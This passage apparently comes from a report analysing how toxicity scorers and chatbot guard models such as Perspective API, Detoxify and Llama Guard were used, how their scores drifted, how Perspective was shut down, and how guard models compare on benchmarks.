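This figure also limits the share of uncivil tweets to at most about 20%, if the search over thresholds included flagging every tweet. Flagging every tweet gives an F1 of 2h / (1 + h), where h is the uncivil share, and a larger share would have put that F1 above 0.33.

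A filter that is poor at judging single tweets may still be able to follow a trend. With recall r and false-positive rate f, the share of tweets it flags is

flagged share = r × h + f × (1 − h)

If a filter's recall and false-positive rate stay the same, and recall is the higher of the two, the flagged share rises whenever incivility does. Take a hypothetical filter with 50% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, applied to tweets of which 3% are uncivil. Its F1 is 0.32, close to what Gervais and colleagues measured, and it flags 6.35% of tweets. The flagged share would grow by 23% if the uncivil share roughly doubled, from 3% to 6.2%. It would grow by the same amount if incivility stayed at 3% and the false-positive rate rose from 5% to 6.5%, perhaps because politicians had begun to talk more about race or religion. Researchers can't tell which of these happened from the trend in scores alone.

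Hede, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News*, found errors of this kind when they compared whole sources. They used 51 transcripts from February 2019 of the PBS NewsHour, Rachel Maddow's programme on MSNBC and Sean Hannity's on Fox News. Research assistants selected uncivil, civil and random moments. Pairs of other assistants then rated 219 excerpts of about 200 words each for rudeness, hostility, quarrelsomeness and agitation.

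The raters considered Fox the least civil and PBS the most civil. Perspective also rated Fox the least civil, but it rated PBS as significantly less civil than MSNBC. Its scores had a correlation of 0.51 with the human ratings of the excerpts. The researchers also compared the number of uncivil turns that a person and Perspective each found in whole transcripts, and these counts had a correlation of 0.29.

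Much of MSNBC's incivility was sarcasm, which rarely contains rude words. People rated one mocking passage about the White House 7.5 out of 10 for incivility, but Perspective gave it 0.12. Words that are common in news reports, including names for groups such as "Muslim" and "feminist", also raised the scores of neutral passages. Few of these false increases pushed a score above 0.5. Perspective flagged only one of the excerpts that people rated as civil or borderline, so a moderator using a threshold would hardly have noticed the problem. It mattered for researchers who average scores, because the average includes all the small errors.

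Checking the threshold by hand can reduce false alarms, but it doesn't help with sarcasm. *Political Elites in the Attention Economy* (2024) used Detoxify's original model to find uncivil posts by US legislators, and chose a threshold of 0.82 after people had labelled a sample. That left 24,242 tweets, or 0.8% of the total.

Researchers can now give a language model their own definition. *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* (2025) used GPT-4.1 in May 2026 to score politicians' tweets from 0 to 3, with instructions to treat criticism of policies or parties as civil if it contained no insults or contempt. The model received no information about the politician, party or country. Because the reported rise was measured with a different tool, it gives some support to the direction of Frimer and colleagues' result, but it doesn't confirm the 23%.

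### Nudity filters and generated images

Image filters have also been used on new kinds of input. Yahoo's 2016 model, for example, did not cover drawings or cartoons. Image generators can produce images that look like photographs, oil paintings or cartoons, so a filter made for photographs may receive many images in styles its developers never tested it on.

Human-made images have changed too. *VMODA* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes collages, pictures combined with text, and images in which the objectionable part is a small detail or only implied. Older filters often miss these. The paper's system enlarges parts of a picture, describes them in words and compares the descriptions with a set of rules. The paper reports accuracy improvements of up to 54.3% over existing tools, though the typical gain was smaller.

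They also found inconsistent or debatable labels in five popular test sets and sent corrections to the maintainers, two of whom had accepted them. Some of the errors attributed to older filters may therefore have been errors in the tests. Some disagreement over labels is unavoidable because platforms and countries have different rules about what is acceptable.

*Hate in Plain Sight* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that six image filters caught at most 24.5% of one kind of AI-generated hateful image. This is a serious failure, but a filter that misses hateful images might still recognise generated nudity.

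### When one scorer filters, labels and grades

These uses are more dangerous when combined. Hartmann and colleagues describe how Perspective was eventually used to label training data, filter it and evaluate the finished models.

Suppose a scorer wrongly rates the harmless sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic. A developer uses it to filter a set of web pages, which removes pages containing such sentences. A researcher uses its scores as labels to train a method for steering language models, which then steers them away from the same sentences. A model built with both will seldom mention gay people. When the developer tests the model with the original scorer, it does very well because it rarely writes the sentences that the scorer gets wrong. The model appears to produce less abuse, but part of the improvement comes from removing harmless speech, which can't be detected from the scores alone.

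The opposite error is just as hard to see. If the scorer misses sarcastic abuse, pages containing it stay in the training data, labelled as harmless, and the final test doesn't count the model's imitations of it as toxic. The table shows a hypothetical extreme case in which filtering removes everything the scorer flags as toxic.

| Per 1,000 texts a model writes | Before filtering | After filtering |
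|---|---|---|
| Abuse that the scorer recognises | 15 | 0 |
| Abuse that the scorer misses | 5 | 5 |
| Harmless texts that the scorer flags | 10 | 0 |
| Toxicity according to the scorer | 2.5% | 0% |
| Actual toxicity | 2.0% | 0.5% |

The developer in this example has made real progress, but the scorer reports complete success because it can't detect the remaining abuse or the loss of the harmless texts.

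Real studies have come close to this arrangement. Welbl and colleagues filtered their training data with Perspective because it most closely matched the test they would use afterwards. They filtered the model's output with another classifier, so that Perspective wouldn't both select the text and grade it. But they trained that classifier on Civil Comments, with labels collected by Jigsaw's researchers. Two classifiers that learned from similar comments and raters may well share mistakes, so using a different model is only a partial safeguard.

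Human ratings avoid this circularity, and they confirmed much of the improvement. Human raters found that the average toxicity of the model's continuations of tweets in African American English fell from 0.11 to 0.02 after the strictest training filter. For tweets in white-aligned English, it fell from 0.10 to 0.04. The ratings also showed that most of the remaining alarms were false.

### The case for using the filters anyway

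Many people who used these filters knew about their faults. In the paper that introduced RealToxicityPrompts, Gehman and colleagues warned about bias against minorities. They used Perspective anyway, partly because they had at least 80 gigabytes of text to score, too much for people to label. Perspective was free, took about a tenth of a second per text and eventually covered 18 languages. Hartmann and colleagues, among its harshest critics, accept that it beat academic hate-speech models in real-world tests. The lack of a better tool was therefore a good reason to use Perspective on millions of texts in 2020, but a weaker one for a study of a few thousand tweets, which people could have labelled.

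Using the same scorer also let researchers compare their results. *GLaM* (2021), a paper on a Google language model, used RealToxicityPrompts and Perspective "like the previous studies". Welbl and colleagues said they kept Perspective's definition of toxicity for comparability. Such comparisons work only if everyone uses the same version of the scorer, which Jigsaw's retraining later prevented, and if the scorer's errors affect all the models about equally. A model that avoids talking about gay people scores better than one that discusses them politely, even when developers test both in the same way.

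The third defence is that a coarse filter is often good enough, and the evidence mostly supports this for large differences. Perspective scores distinguished Welbl and colleagues' filtered models from the unfiltered one, and removing just 15% of pages brought a large improvement. The scores were unreliable for comparing dialects or ranking PBS against MSNBC, where the differences were smaller or errors affected one side more than the other.

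Whether a coarse filter is good enough for training data also depends on how much similar text remains. C4 could lose 6.2% of its pages in white-aligned English and still have hundreds of millions left. African American English made up only about one page in 900 before the list removed 42% of those pages.

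## From 2023: Perspective API's changing scores and its closure

Perspective API is free but not open source. A program sends text to Google's servers and gets back scores, and nobody outside Google can download the model that produces them. Jigsaw (2021) nevertheless called the service "free, open source" when it announced that Perspective was handling 500 million requests a day. Jigsaw has published datasets, papers and code, which it describes on its *Research* page.

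Unlike Detoxify and Yahoo's image filter, Perspective was retrained for years, but Jigsaw gave users no way to stay on an earlier version.

### Years of retraining

Jigsaw launched Perspective in February 2017 and tested it with The New York Times, The Guardian, The Economist and Wikipedia (Nieman Lab, 2017). Complaints of bias followed within months. Jigsaw replied that it was "constantly refining the models" (Roberts, 2017), and in 2021 it still promised to "continuously train and retrain" them. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Tran and colleagues, 2022) describes a single model for many languages that reads text as characters instead of splitting it into word fragments from a fixed set. Its developers wanted it to handle the new slang that online communities keep inventing.

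Moderators had good reason to welcome this upkeep. According to Jigsaw's own publicity, Perspective helped the New York Times open comments on about a third more articles, and Cofina, a Portuguese publisher, said it needed 60% less human moderation.

But a fixed threshold may catch different comments after each retraining. The older software of Coral, a commenting system for news sites, asked commenters to reconsider their wording if they scored above a default threshold of 0.8.

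Lucy Vasserman, Perspective's lead engineer, told Tech Brew in *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023) that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic also used the tool to evaluate their models' output and reduce harmful training data. Requests to Jigsaw sometimes spiked when a company wanted millions or billions of texts scored within days, according to OODA Loop. In *Google's Jigsaw Was Fighting Toxic Speech With AI*, tedlistens quotes Vasserman urging some care, since Jigsaw had built the tool for "humans talking to humans".

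### The same sentences, scored again

In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured how far the scores had moved. In February 2023, they rescored the sentences in RealToxicityPrompts, which Gehman and colleagues had scored with Perspective before September 2020. Gehman's team had picked 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the scale.

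| Toxicity score of the whole sentence | Sentences, 2020 | Sentences, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 25,000 | 48,600 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 25,000 | 25,796 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 25,000 | 19,719 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 25,000 | 5,228 |

The prompts are the first halves of these sentences, and those scoring above 0.5 count as toxic. The number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46%, although the researchers report 49%. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way.

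Many of the largest changes were clearly improvements. The opening words of a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01. "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" fell from 0.84 to 0.11, and "Are you developing an IoT product" from 0.78 to 0.02. A prompt containing "consummate bullshitters" rose from 0.10 to 0.78. Most of the biggest increases involved swear words run together with other words, which a model that reads characters should be better at spotting. But the researchers printed only the 20 most extreme cases, so these examples are weak evidence about the thousands of prompts that crossed the threshold by a smaller margin.

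The 46% also overstates how lenient Perspective became. High-scoring sentences are rare on the web, and some score highly only because the classifier made a mistake. Gehman's team took as many sentences from the top quarter of the score range as from the bottom, so they collected many of the 2020 version's false alarms and relatively few of the ordinary sentences that a later version might wrongly flag. The number of toxic prompts would therefore probably have fallen even if the 2023 version had been just as strict about real abuse.

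### Why old and new scores don't mix

Researchers who tested a language model on RealToxicityPrompts reported its results separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts. They usually took the prompt scores from the 2020 release but got new scores for their model's output, so a single result combined scores from two versions of Perspective.

To illustrate the effect, suppose the 2023 version flags at least one of a language model's continuations for 80% of the prompts that the 2023 version itself considers toxic, 30% of the roughly 10,300 prompts that only the 2020 version considered toxic, and 20% of the prompts that neither version considered toxic.

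| Prompts grouped by | Flagged after toxic prompts | Flagged after non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 scores | 56% | 20% |
| 2023 scores | 80% | 21% |

The model's writing is identical in both rows. The old grouping counts thousands of sentences about things like football clubs and arthropods as toxic prompts, and the model's mostly harmless continuations of them lower that group's average. Moving these prompts to the non-toxic group raises both averages, because they lead to less abuse than the remaining toxic prompts but slightly more than the prompts already in the non-toxic group.

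Pozzobon and colleagues found this pattern when they re-scored the text that five older language models had written for the original benchmark. Re-scoring only the continuations made the models look less toxic than in the published results, but re-scoring the prompts as well made them look more toxic again, especially after toxic prompts. A developer who kept the old prompt scores could therefore have thought a model was safer than it would have looked with both prompts and continuations scored by the 2023 version of Perspective.

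Copying a competing method's results from an earlier paper causes a different error. If Perspective has since started giving lower toxicity scores, a new method gets an advantage simply because its output was scored last. UDDIA, a 2022 technique for steering a model away from toxic and biased text, had been compared with methods whose results came from a 2021 paper. When the researchers re-scored UDDIA's output only months after its publication, its average worst-case toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6%. They could find no announcement from Jigsaw to explain so large a change.

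When the same version of the API scored every method's output, UDDIA did worse relative to the other methods than it had in its own paper. DAPT, an older method that trains a model further on selected non-toxic text, did better, and the rest kept roughly the same relative positions. This is what one would expect if UDDIA's original scores came from a later, more lenient version than the scores it was compared with.

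### A ranking that moved

Stanford's HELM, a collection of tests for comparing language models, had the same problem with its toxicity ranking. Each model wrote five continuations of each of 1,000 prompts, and HELM kept the Perspective scores from when the model was added. In April 2023, when HELM was less than six months old, Pozzobon and colleagues re-scored the stored text of all 37 models.

The share of continuations flagged as toxic changed for 13 models. This changed 24 ranks, because a model's rank can change when other models' scores do. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd, where first is the least toxic. The average worst-case score, another measure, changed for 18 models and altered 21 ranks.

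The model jumped 12 places even though its toxic share fell only from 10.7% to 9.0%. After the re-scoring, the models in 23rd and 34th place were 1.1 percentage points apart. The least toxic models, most of them made by Cohere, hardly moved. All four researchers worked at Cohere or its research lab. HELM's ranking could still separate the best models from the worst, but the order in the lower half, where scores were close, depended partly on when each model was added.

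Jigsaw announced changes on a mailing list, but told users that it couldn't notify them of every update and that scores might change without notice. The researchers asked Jigsaw to number its versions. They advised everyone else to publish their models' outputs with the scores and the scoring date, so that others could rescore them. Maintainers of a benchmark that keeps adding models could also rescore a small fixed set of texts each time. If those scores had changed, they would know that all the older results needed updating.

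Version pinning would have avoided most of these problems, though Jigsaw would have had to pay to keep several models running. Even with just a version number on each score, researchers could have seen when two results came from different versions and should not be compared.

### How researchers came to depend on it

To find out how widely researchers used Perspective, Hartmann and colleagues searched three catalogues of academic papers, which returned 768 records. After removing duplicates and irrelevant papers, they obtained the full text of 397. The lead researcher read the passages that mentioned Perspective and decided whether each study had used it, and for what. The team then checked these decisions with a language model. Its labels matched 97% of the decisions about whether to include a paper but only 80% of those about type of use, and the team changed three labels after looking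 again.

This left 229 papers, and the team found 12 more while tracing datasets. Of the 241, 18 were critiques of Perspective itself. The true total must be higher, since the team couldn't obtain 57 of the papers it wanted and its search had missed those 12. Most of the papers the team rejected used Jigsaw's contest data but not Perspective, so Perspective's influence extends beyond the people who sent it text.

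Perspective was helped by its timing. It arrived in 2017, when online harassment was a prominent political issue and Germany passed a law requiring platforms to remove clearly illegal posts. It was also free, came from a Google unit that had worked with Wikipedia's parent organisation, and had better documentation than most commercial rivals. Its popularity then became another reason to use it. Once RealToxicityPrompts and HELM relied on its scores, researchers with new methods needed Perspective scores to compare their results with earlier work, and later researchers had the same reason to use it with each new paper.

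Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for this cycle is mostly qualitative. A survey of papers that used Perspective can't show how many researchers considered another tool or why they rejected it. The explanation is still plausible, and it makes the re-scoring results more awkward, because people kept using Perspective for a comparability that it only partly provided.

### The closure

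In early January 2026, Jigsaw told users that it would shut Perspective down. In the message, copied in *Add Perspective API* (qixils, 2026), Jigsaw mentioned "thousands of partners, including major publishers and platforms". According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will run until 31 December 2026. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access or higher limits in February, and it isn't helping users move to another tool.

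Jigsaw attributes the closure to lower demand for a separate tool of this kind as AI has advanced, and to a change in its own mission. It now says its purpose is to give people more influence over the decisions that affect them, through projects such as AI-assisted national focus groups and town-hall meetings. It has published no recent figures on Perspective's use, so outsiders can't check how far demand has fallen.

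Some large customers had alternatives. OpenWeb, which runs comment sections for publishers and was one of the partners Jigsaw praised in 2021, already had its own moderation model months before the closure announcement, according to its *Release Notes August 2025* (2025). Its *Release Notes May 2026* (2026) describe making its hate-speech and harm models more lenient towards sports talk during the World Cup. Operators with their own models can make such a change for a single tournament, while Perspective's users had to wait for Jigsaw to do it.

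Smaller sites depend more on whoever makes their software. Discourse, which makes forum software, had a plugin that sent posts to Perspective and let administrators set one threshold for warning the writer and another for alerting moderators. On 12 January 2026, a staff member told users to switch to "AI + Automation" (Falco (2026), in *Discourse Google Perspective API*), meaning a general language model that follows a forum's own instructions. Discourse has since contacted customers who used the plugin to direct them to a newer feature built on what it calls "Decision models", which it describes as very cheap and includes in all its hosting plans.

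This gives a forum more control, since it can tell the model that swearing is fine but insulting newcomers isn't. It also leaves administrators with some of the upkeep that Jigsaw used to do. One user complained that Gemini Flash 2.0, a Google language model, was no longer good enough for their community. Someone replied that it was several versions behind and suggested the current one. Each forum now has to notice such problems, choose a newer model and check that its instructions still work.

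The closure will prevent researchers from repeating old measurements. From January, nobody will be able to run HELM's toxicity test with its original scorer, Perspective API. HELM entered maintenance mode on 1 June 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*. Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy* warns that tests relying on outside services may break.

### An archive of the final scores

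To save what they could of Perspective's scores, Hartmann and colleagues sent it the contents of 77 public datasets and benchmarks between 22 May and 28 August 2026. They got scores for 5.9 million of the 6.16 million records. Most of the records that failed were in languages Perspective doesn't support, such as Turkish and Finnish. Civil Comments, the archive of news-site comments, accounts for about a third of the records.

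For each text, the archive contains scores for toxicity, severe toxicity, identity attacks, insults, profanity and threats. It also records the time of the request, the nearest available substitute for a version number. Developers of a new classifier can run it on the same texts and see where its scores differ from Perspective's from mid-2026. Researchers can't use the archive to recover the versions used in most of the 241 papers, or to get a score for a text that isn't in it.

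Someone could also train an imitation of Perspective on the archived scores. The imitation could score new texts, but it would also learn Perspective's errors. The researchers advise using the archive only for historical comparison and, where possible, human labels for new evaluations.

### What a replacement would need

Hartmann and colleagues also drew up ten requirements for a successor, each based on something that had gone wrong with Perspective.

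| Requirement | What the successor's developers should do |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Number every version and record which one produced each result |
| Validity | State what the tool measures and where it stops being reliable |
| Context | Accept information about the speaker, the target and the earlier conversation |
| Uncertainty | Make scores reflect how much people agree |
| Languages | Test and report on each language separately |
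| Independence | Keep the tool open source and outside any one company's control |
| Transparency | Let outsiders inspect the weights, training data and labelling rules |
| Legitimacy | Define toxicity with the communities affected, and preserve their disagreements |
| Accountability | Have outsiders audit the tool regularly, and publish the findings and fixes |
| Sustainability | Spread the funding so that one funder's exit can't end the service |

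They don't think any current classifier is good enough. Detoxify, which they call the most used open alternative, was trained on data that uses Jigsaw's definition of toxicity, and it covers only seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but it has a fixed list of 13 categories, and OpenAI can change the model behind the name that users request. OpenAI also ended access to its older text-moderation models in October 2025, according to a developer's note on Drupal (2025), a site for people who build websites with Drupal.

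Open-weight guard models, such as Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, do better in one respect because users can include a definition of harm in the input. But two researchers may write different definitions, and few people carefully track versions of their instructions. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that no available classifier meets both the reproducibility and validity requirements.

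This criticism is a little too harsh about the reproducibility of open-weight models. A researcher who saves a guard model's file, its settings and the exact instructions can repeat a measurement years later, which was never possible with Perspective. The main problem is that researchers don't routinely do this. The team itself recommends open-weight models with clear versions until something better exists. Validity is harder to achieve, because someone has to test whether the model's judgements match a stated definition, in each language and for each kind of text. The team didn't run such tests on the alternatives or estimate what a successor would cost.

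Meta set a precedent for handing over a project in 2022, when it transferred Dynabench, a platform it had created for building difficult tests of AI models, to the non-profit MLCommons. Hartmann and colleagues asked Jigsaw to do something similar, or at least to release its models for each language, its instructions to annotators and its remaining data on scores. Jigsaw's closure notice contains no such offer, and there was no sign of a release by early December 2026.

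Jigsaw may not be free to publish everything, since it built Perspective with another Google team, and the researchers ask only for what ownership permits. Releasing the weights would also let people test ways of evading the filter in private, but this is a weak objection because Google is about to retire the model, and anyone with access to the free service could already test different wordings.

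If Jigsaw did publish the weights, researchers could keep using them indefinitely, but the model would be frozen, like Yahoo's image filter and Detoxify. An open licence would let someone else take over the retraining, but it wouldn't oblige anyone to collect new labels. Groups such as ROOST, a non-profit that supports open-source safety tools, are trying to share this kind of work.

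## From 2023: guard models for chatbots

In 2023, companies began publishing guard models for chatbot messages. Comment filters had been trained on insults, threats and opinions that people posted for others to read, but people mostly send a chatbot questions and instructions. Even a polite request can be for help with a crime.

### Comment filters on real prompts

*ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested existing filters on prompts that people typed into the public demo of Vicuna, an open chatbot, between 30 March and 12 April 2023. The dataset has 10,166 prompts, each the first message of a conversation. To save work, the researchers ran a first batch of 7,599 through Perspective API and counted the 4,668 with the lowest scores as harmless. They labelled the rest of the batch by hand, along with 2,756 more prompts. About 7.1% of the final set was toxic. The table gives results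 for the hand-labelled prompts in the test half.

| Filter | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API, threshold 0.7 | 91% | 2.7% | 0.05 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 84% | 12% | 0.21 |
| ToxDectRoberta | 76% | 22% | 0.35 |
| HateBERT | 6% | 77% | 0.12 |

Perspective was nearly always right when it flagged a prompt, but it missed 97% of the toxic ones. HateBERT, an open hate-speech model, caught most of them, but it was no more precise than flagging prompts at random. All four filters did worse on prompts written to trick the chatbot.

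Much of Perspective's failure came from the usual threshold of 0.7. In a trial, Lin and colleagues estimated that a threshold of about 0.04 would miss only one toxic prompt in 48, and it cleared 61% of the prompts in the first batch. The scores therefore ranked prompts quite well. An operator could have used Perspective to choose which prompts to review, but not to block toxic prompts at 0.7.

The researchers also trained the same small language model, RoBERTa, on several datasets and tested each version on their prompts. F1 was 0.28 after training on Jigsaw's comments, 0.52 after training on abuse aimed at earlier conversational systems, and 0.72 after training on the other half of ToxicChat. This is good evidence that chatbots needed their own training data. The 0.72 is probably higher than the model would score on later prompts, though, because the training and test prompts were split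 at random from the same two weeks.

### From a conversation to a verdict

A guard model starts as a general language model, which its developers fine-tune on labelled prompts and replies. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* page for Llama Guard 4 shows how an operator then uses it:

1. The operator's software fills in a template with a list of hazard categories, the conversation so far, and an instruction to assess only the last message.
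2. The guard model generates either "safe" or "unsafe". After "unsafe", it adds a second line with the codes of the violated categories, such as S2 for non-violent crimes.
3. The software reads the answer and lets the message through, blocks it or sends it to a person.

The software must leave out the chatbot's reply when it checks a user's message. It includes both when it checks the reply, because the user's request may show what the reply would help someone do. Checking both the message and the reply therefore takes two runs.

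*SingGuard* (2026), which describes a newer guard model, puts the task in a formula:

f_θ(x, P) → (y, z, c)

Here x is the content, P is the list of rules, and θ is the model's weights. The output is a verdict y, an optional explanation z and the violated category c. Detoxify has no P, since its labels are fixed in its weights. An operator can edit a guard model's P without changing θ, but how well the model follows the edited rules depends on its training. Meta invites developers to rewrite Llama Guard's category descriptions, but *TRACE* (2026), a test of safety in reasoning models, classifies all four generations of Llama Guard as not supporting user-defined categories.

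A one-word verdict gives the operator no threshold to adjust. Google's ShieldGemma returns a probability instead, which it gets by comparing how strongly the model favours "yes" and "no" as its next word. Shieldstral, a guard model from the French company Mistral, does the same. If z_yes and z_no are the model's raw numbers for the two words, then

score = e^(z_yes) / (e^(z_yes) + e^(z_no))

This is the softmax that distorted Detoxify's scores on Hugging Face. It is suitable here because the answer can't be both yes and no.

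### New models in place of updates

The table is based on *TRACE*, Meta's documentation and the sources named below it. Sizes are in billions of parameters, and the list is incomplete for some families.

| Guard model | Developer | Year | Built on | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Meta | 2023 | Llama 2 | 7 |
| Llama Guard 2 | Meta | 2024 | Llama 3 | 8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Meta | 2024 | Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | 1, 8, 11 |
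| ShieldGemma | Google | 2024 | Gemma 2 | 2, 9 |
| WildGuard | Allen Institute for AI | 2024 | Mistral 7B v0.3 | 7 |
| Granite Guardian | IBM | paper 2025 | Granite | several |
| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba | 2025 | Qwen3 | includes 8 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Meta | 2025 | Llama 4 | 12 |
| Shieldstral | Mistral | 2026 | a Mistral model | 3.8 |

The dates for Granite Guardian and Qwen3Guard come from the reference list of *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for guard models that apply written rules.

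Unitary retrained Detoxify's models in 2021 and kept their names. Meta has instead published a new guard model with each generation of Llama. Llama Guard 4, for example, uses the same tokenizer (which splits text into fragments) and image-processing component as the Llama 4 chat models. Developers can't simply move what an 8-billion-parameter guard has learned into a 12-billion-parameter model of a different design, so they have to train the new one. Adapting most guard models to a different list of harms also requires retraining, because their list is built into their weights, according to Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026).

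Outsiders can't rebuild Llama Guard 2, 3 or 4 from scratch, because Meta used in-house data. WildGuard is easier to rebuild, since its developers published the 86,759 training examples.

The old versions mostly remain available. In August 2026, *TRACE* linked to Hugging Face downloads for ShieldGemma, WildGuard and every generation of Llama Guard. Hosting companies also run old versions. Fireworks AI's *Llama Guard 7B* page offered the first Llama Guard in June 2026, and OpenRouter's *Meta* page listed the second in May.

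Meta's pages for the first Llama Guard and for Llama Guard 3 were also still up in spring 2026, with no notice of a successor. The Llama Guard 3 page still said the guard "comes in three flavors now". A reader has to find the Llama Guard 4 page to learn that Meta considers the new model a "drop-in replacement" for the two larger versions of Llama Guard 3. Meta still recommends the smallest version of Llama Guard 3 for uses such as running on a phone.

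Meta was clearer about Prompt Guard, a much smaller classifier that detects attempts to override a chatbot's instructions. On the *Llama Prompt Guard 2* page, Meta tells developers to migrate to the new version. Meta calls this version a drop-in replacement too, but it no longer returns the old "injection" label, so a site's rule for that label would stop working.

Without such notices, people lose track of which version is current. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (September 2026) describes Llama Guard 3 as Meta's latest public guard, although Llama Guard 4 came out in 2025. Meta may also have slowed its work on new versions. In August 2026, its developer site listed newer chat models under the name Muse, but the latest Llama Guard in the menu was still version 4.

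Because the old models are still available, researchers can run three generations of Llama Guard on the same prompts in 2026.

### What a new version asks of its users

Upgrading from the first Llama Guard to the third changes the list of harms the classifier checks for. The first had six categories, including separate ones for illegal weapons and controlled drugs. Llama Guard 3 has 13, or 14 in its 8-billion-parameter version, based on a scheme from the MLCommons consortium. It groups drug and gun crimes with fraud and hacking under "Non-Violent Crimes". A charity that advises drug users could have ignored the old drugs category, but if it ignored "Non-Violent Crimes" it would also stop catching fraud.

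The new list also adds defamation, elections and "Specialized Advice", which covers specialised financial, medical or legal advice. A clinic's chatbot could trigger that last category constantly. The first list stated what a chatbot may do, such as give general information about a drug's chemistry, while the later descriptions contain only prohibitions.

Llama Guard 4 kept the 14 categories, and Meta copied their descriptions unchanged, including a typing error that turns "AI models" into "I models". The markers that separate conversation turns changed, so operators need a new template. A "drop-in" replacement may also give different verdicts, so an operator would have to run both versions on recent conversations to see how often they disagree. Someone switching to ShieldGemma or Shieldstral would also have to choose a threshold.

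Licences differ too. Llama Guard 2 has Meta's acceptable use policy, while Mistral released Shieldstral under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. Some limits carry over between versions. Meta says that neither the image version of Llama Guard 3 nor Llama Guard 4 supports checking AI-generated images, which is a serious gap for a filter meant for AI products.

Several of the guard models published in 2026 are designed to make such changes less frequent. Shieldstral, released as a public preview in August, takes the rule as a yes-or-no question, such as whether a text promotes violence, so an operator can change the question and keep the model. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) report in *Shieldstral* that the model matched or beat much larger models with fixed categories. They work for Mistral, so independent tests would be more convincing. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, from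 2025, also lets the operator supply the policy.

### Independent tests and specialised prompts

GuardBench, presented in November 2024, compares guard models on 40 datasets, some of them in French, German, Italian or Spanish. According to IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*, the four best Granite Guardian models scored 85% or 86%, and the Nvidia and Meta models in the top ten scored between 76% and 82%. IBM had trained Granite Guardian only on English examples, so its results in other languages are encouraging. The comparison covers roughly the 2024 generation of models.

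Later comparisons often reuse old test data. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* tested 14 models on 79,331 samples from four existing datasets, including RealToxicityPrompts from 2020. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (May 2026) introduced a guard model and evaluated it on benchmarks that included ToxicChat and others from 2023 and 2024. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis relies partly on WildGuard's 2024 test set. These tests are useful for comparing models, but a guard could do well on all of them and still miss newer kinds of harmful requests.

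For *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 2,646 technical terms in finance, medicine and law from Wikipedia and had GPT-4o write harmful prompts around them. In one, the user asks how to hide high "haircuts" in asset valuations. A haircut is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, so the user is asking for help in misleading people. Three other language models labelled the prompts, and the researchers kept a prompt only if at least two of the models chose the same category.

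The test set has 2,275 items. The researchers who had worked in banking checked the financial part and almost always agreed with the labels. Nobody with medical or legal expertise checked the rest. The table gives F1 on this set and two older ones. HarmBench is a 2024 collection that includes requests for harmful help.

| Classifier | ToxicChat prompts | HarmBench prompts | ExpGuard prompts | ExpGuard replies |
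|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | 0.319 | 0.049 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| Perspective API | 0.285 | 0.096 | 0.003 | 0.006 |
| Llama Guard | 0.616 | 0.672 | 0.593 | 0.465 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.471 | 0.940 | 0.755 | 0.753 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.537 | 0.989 | 0.711 | 0.842 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.670 | 0.598 | 0.173 | 0.093 |
| WildGuard | 0.707 | 0.987 | 0.844 | 0.774 |
| ExpGuard | 0.747 | 0.992 | 0.933 | 0.927 |

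The comment filters caught almost nothing in the specialised prompts, as expected, because a question about haircuts, for example, contains no abuse. ShieldGemma also did very badly. Its policies cover only four kinds of harm, so much of the test may fall outside them.

Newer versions of Llama Guard don't always perform better. Llama Guard 3 did worse than Llama Guard 2 on specialised prompts but better on replies. Both did worse than the first Llama Guard on ToxicChat's prompts from 2023. Meta's new categories could explain the ToxicChat results, because a model can apply its own categories correctly and still classify prompts differently from ToxicChat's labels.

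Perspective's F1 on ToxicChat is 0.285 here, but Lin and colleagues measured 0.05. A lower threshold could explain the higher score, as could Jigsaw's retraining of Perspective between the two measurements.

Choi and colleagues' own model, ExpGuard, had an F1 score 0.089 higher than WildGuard's on the specialised prompts. When they removed the specialised examples from its training data, its F1 fell from 0.933 to 0.853, almost the same as WildGuard's, so nearly all of the lead came from training on prompts made in the same way as the test prompts. Such training may still help a bank whose customers ask similar questions, but the result doesn't show how well ExpGuard would do on prompts from another source.

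For replies, removing those examples lowered F1 by only 0.007. This may be because the researchers used one language model to write the compliant replies and another to write the refusals, so a guard could learn the difference in style from any part of the training data. The paper also reports a lead of 15.3 points over WildGuard on replies, but one of Nvidia's Aegis guards came closer, scoring 0.872, or 5.5 points behind.

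### Tests built from rules and agents' actions

*Poly-Guard* (2025) built its test items from written safety rules, including those of the EU's AI Act. Its conference abstract reports that many of the 19 guard models it tested did well on some risks and badly on others. On the AI Act items, average F1 rose from 0.130 for the first Llama Guard to 0.478 for the second and 0.504 for the smallest version of the third.

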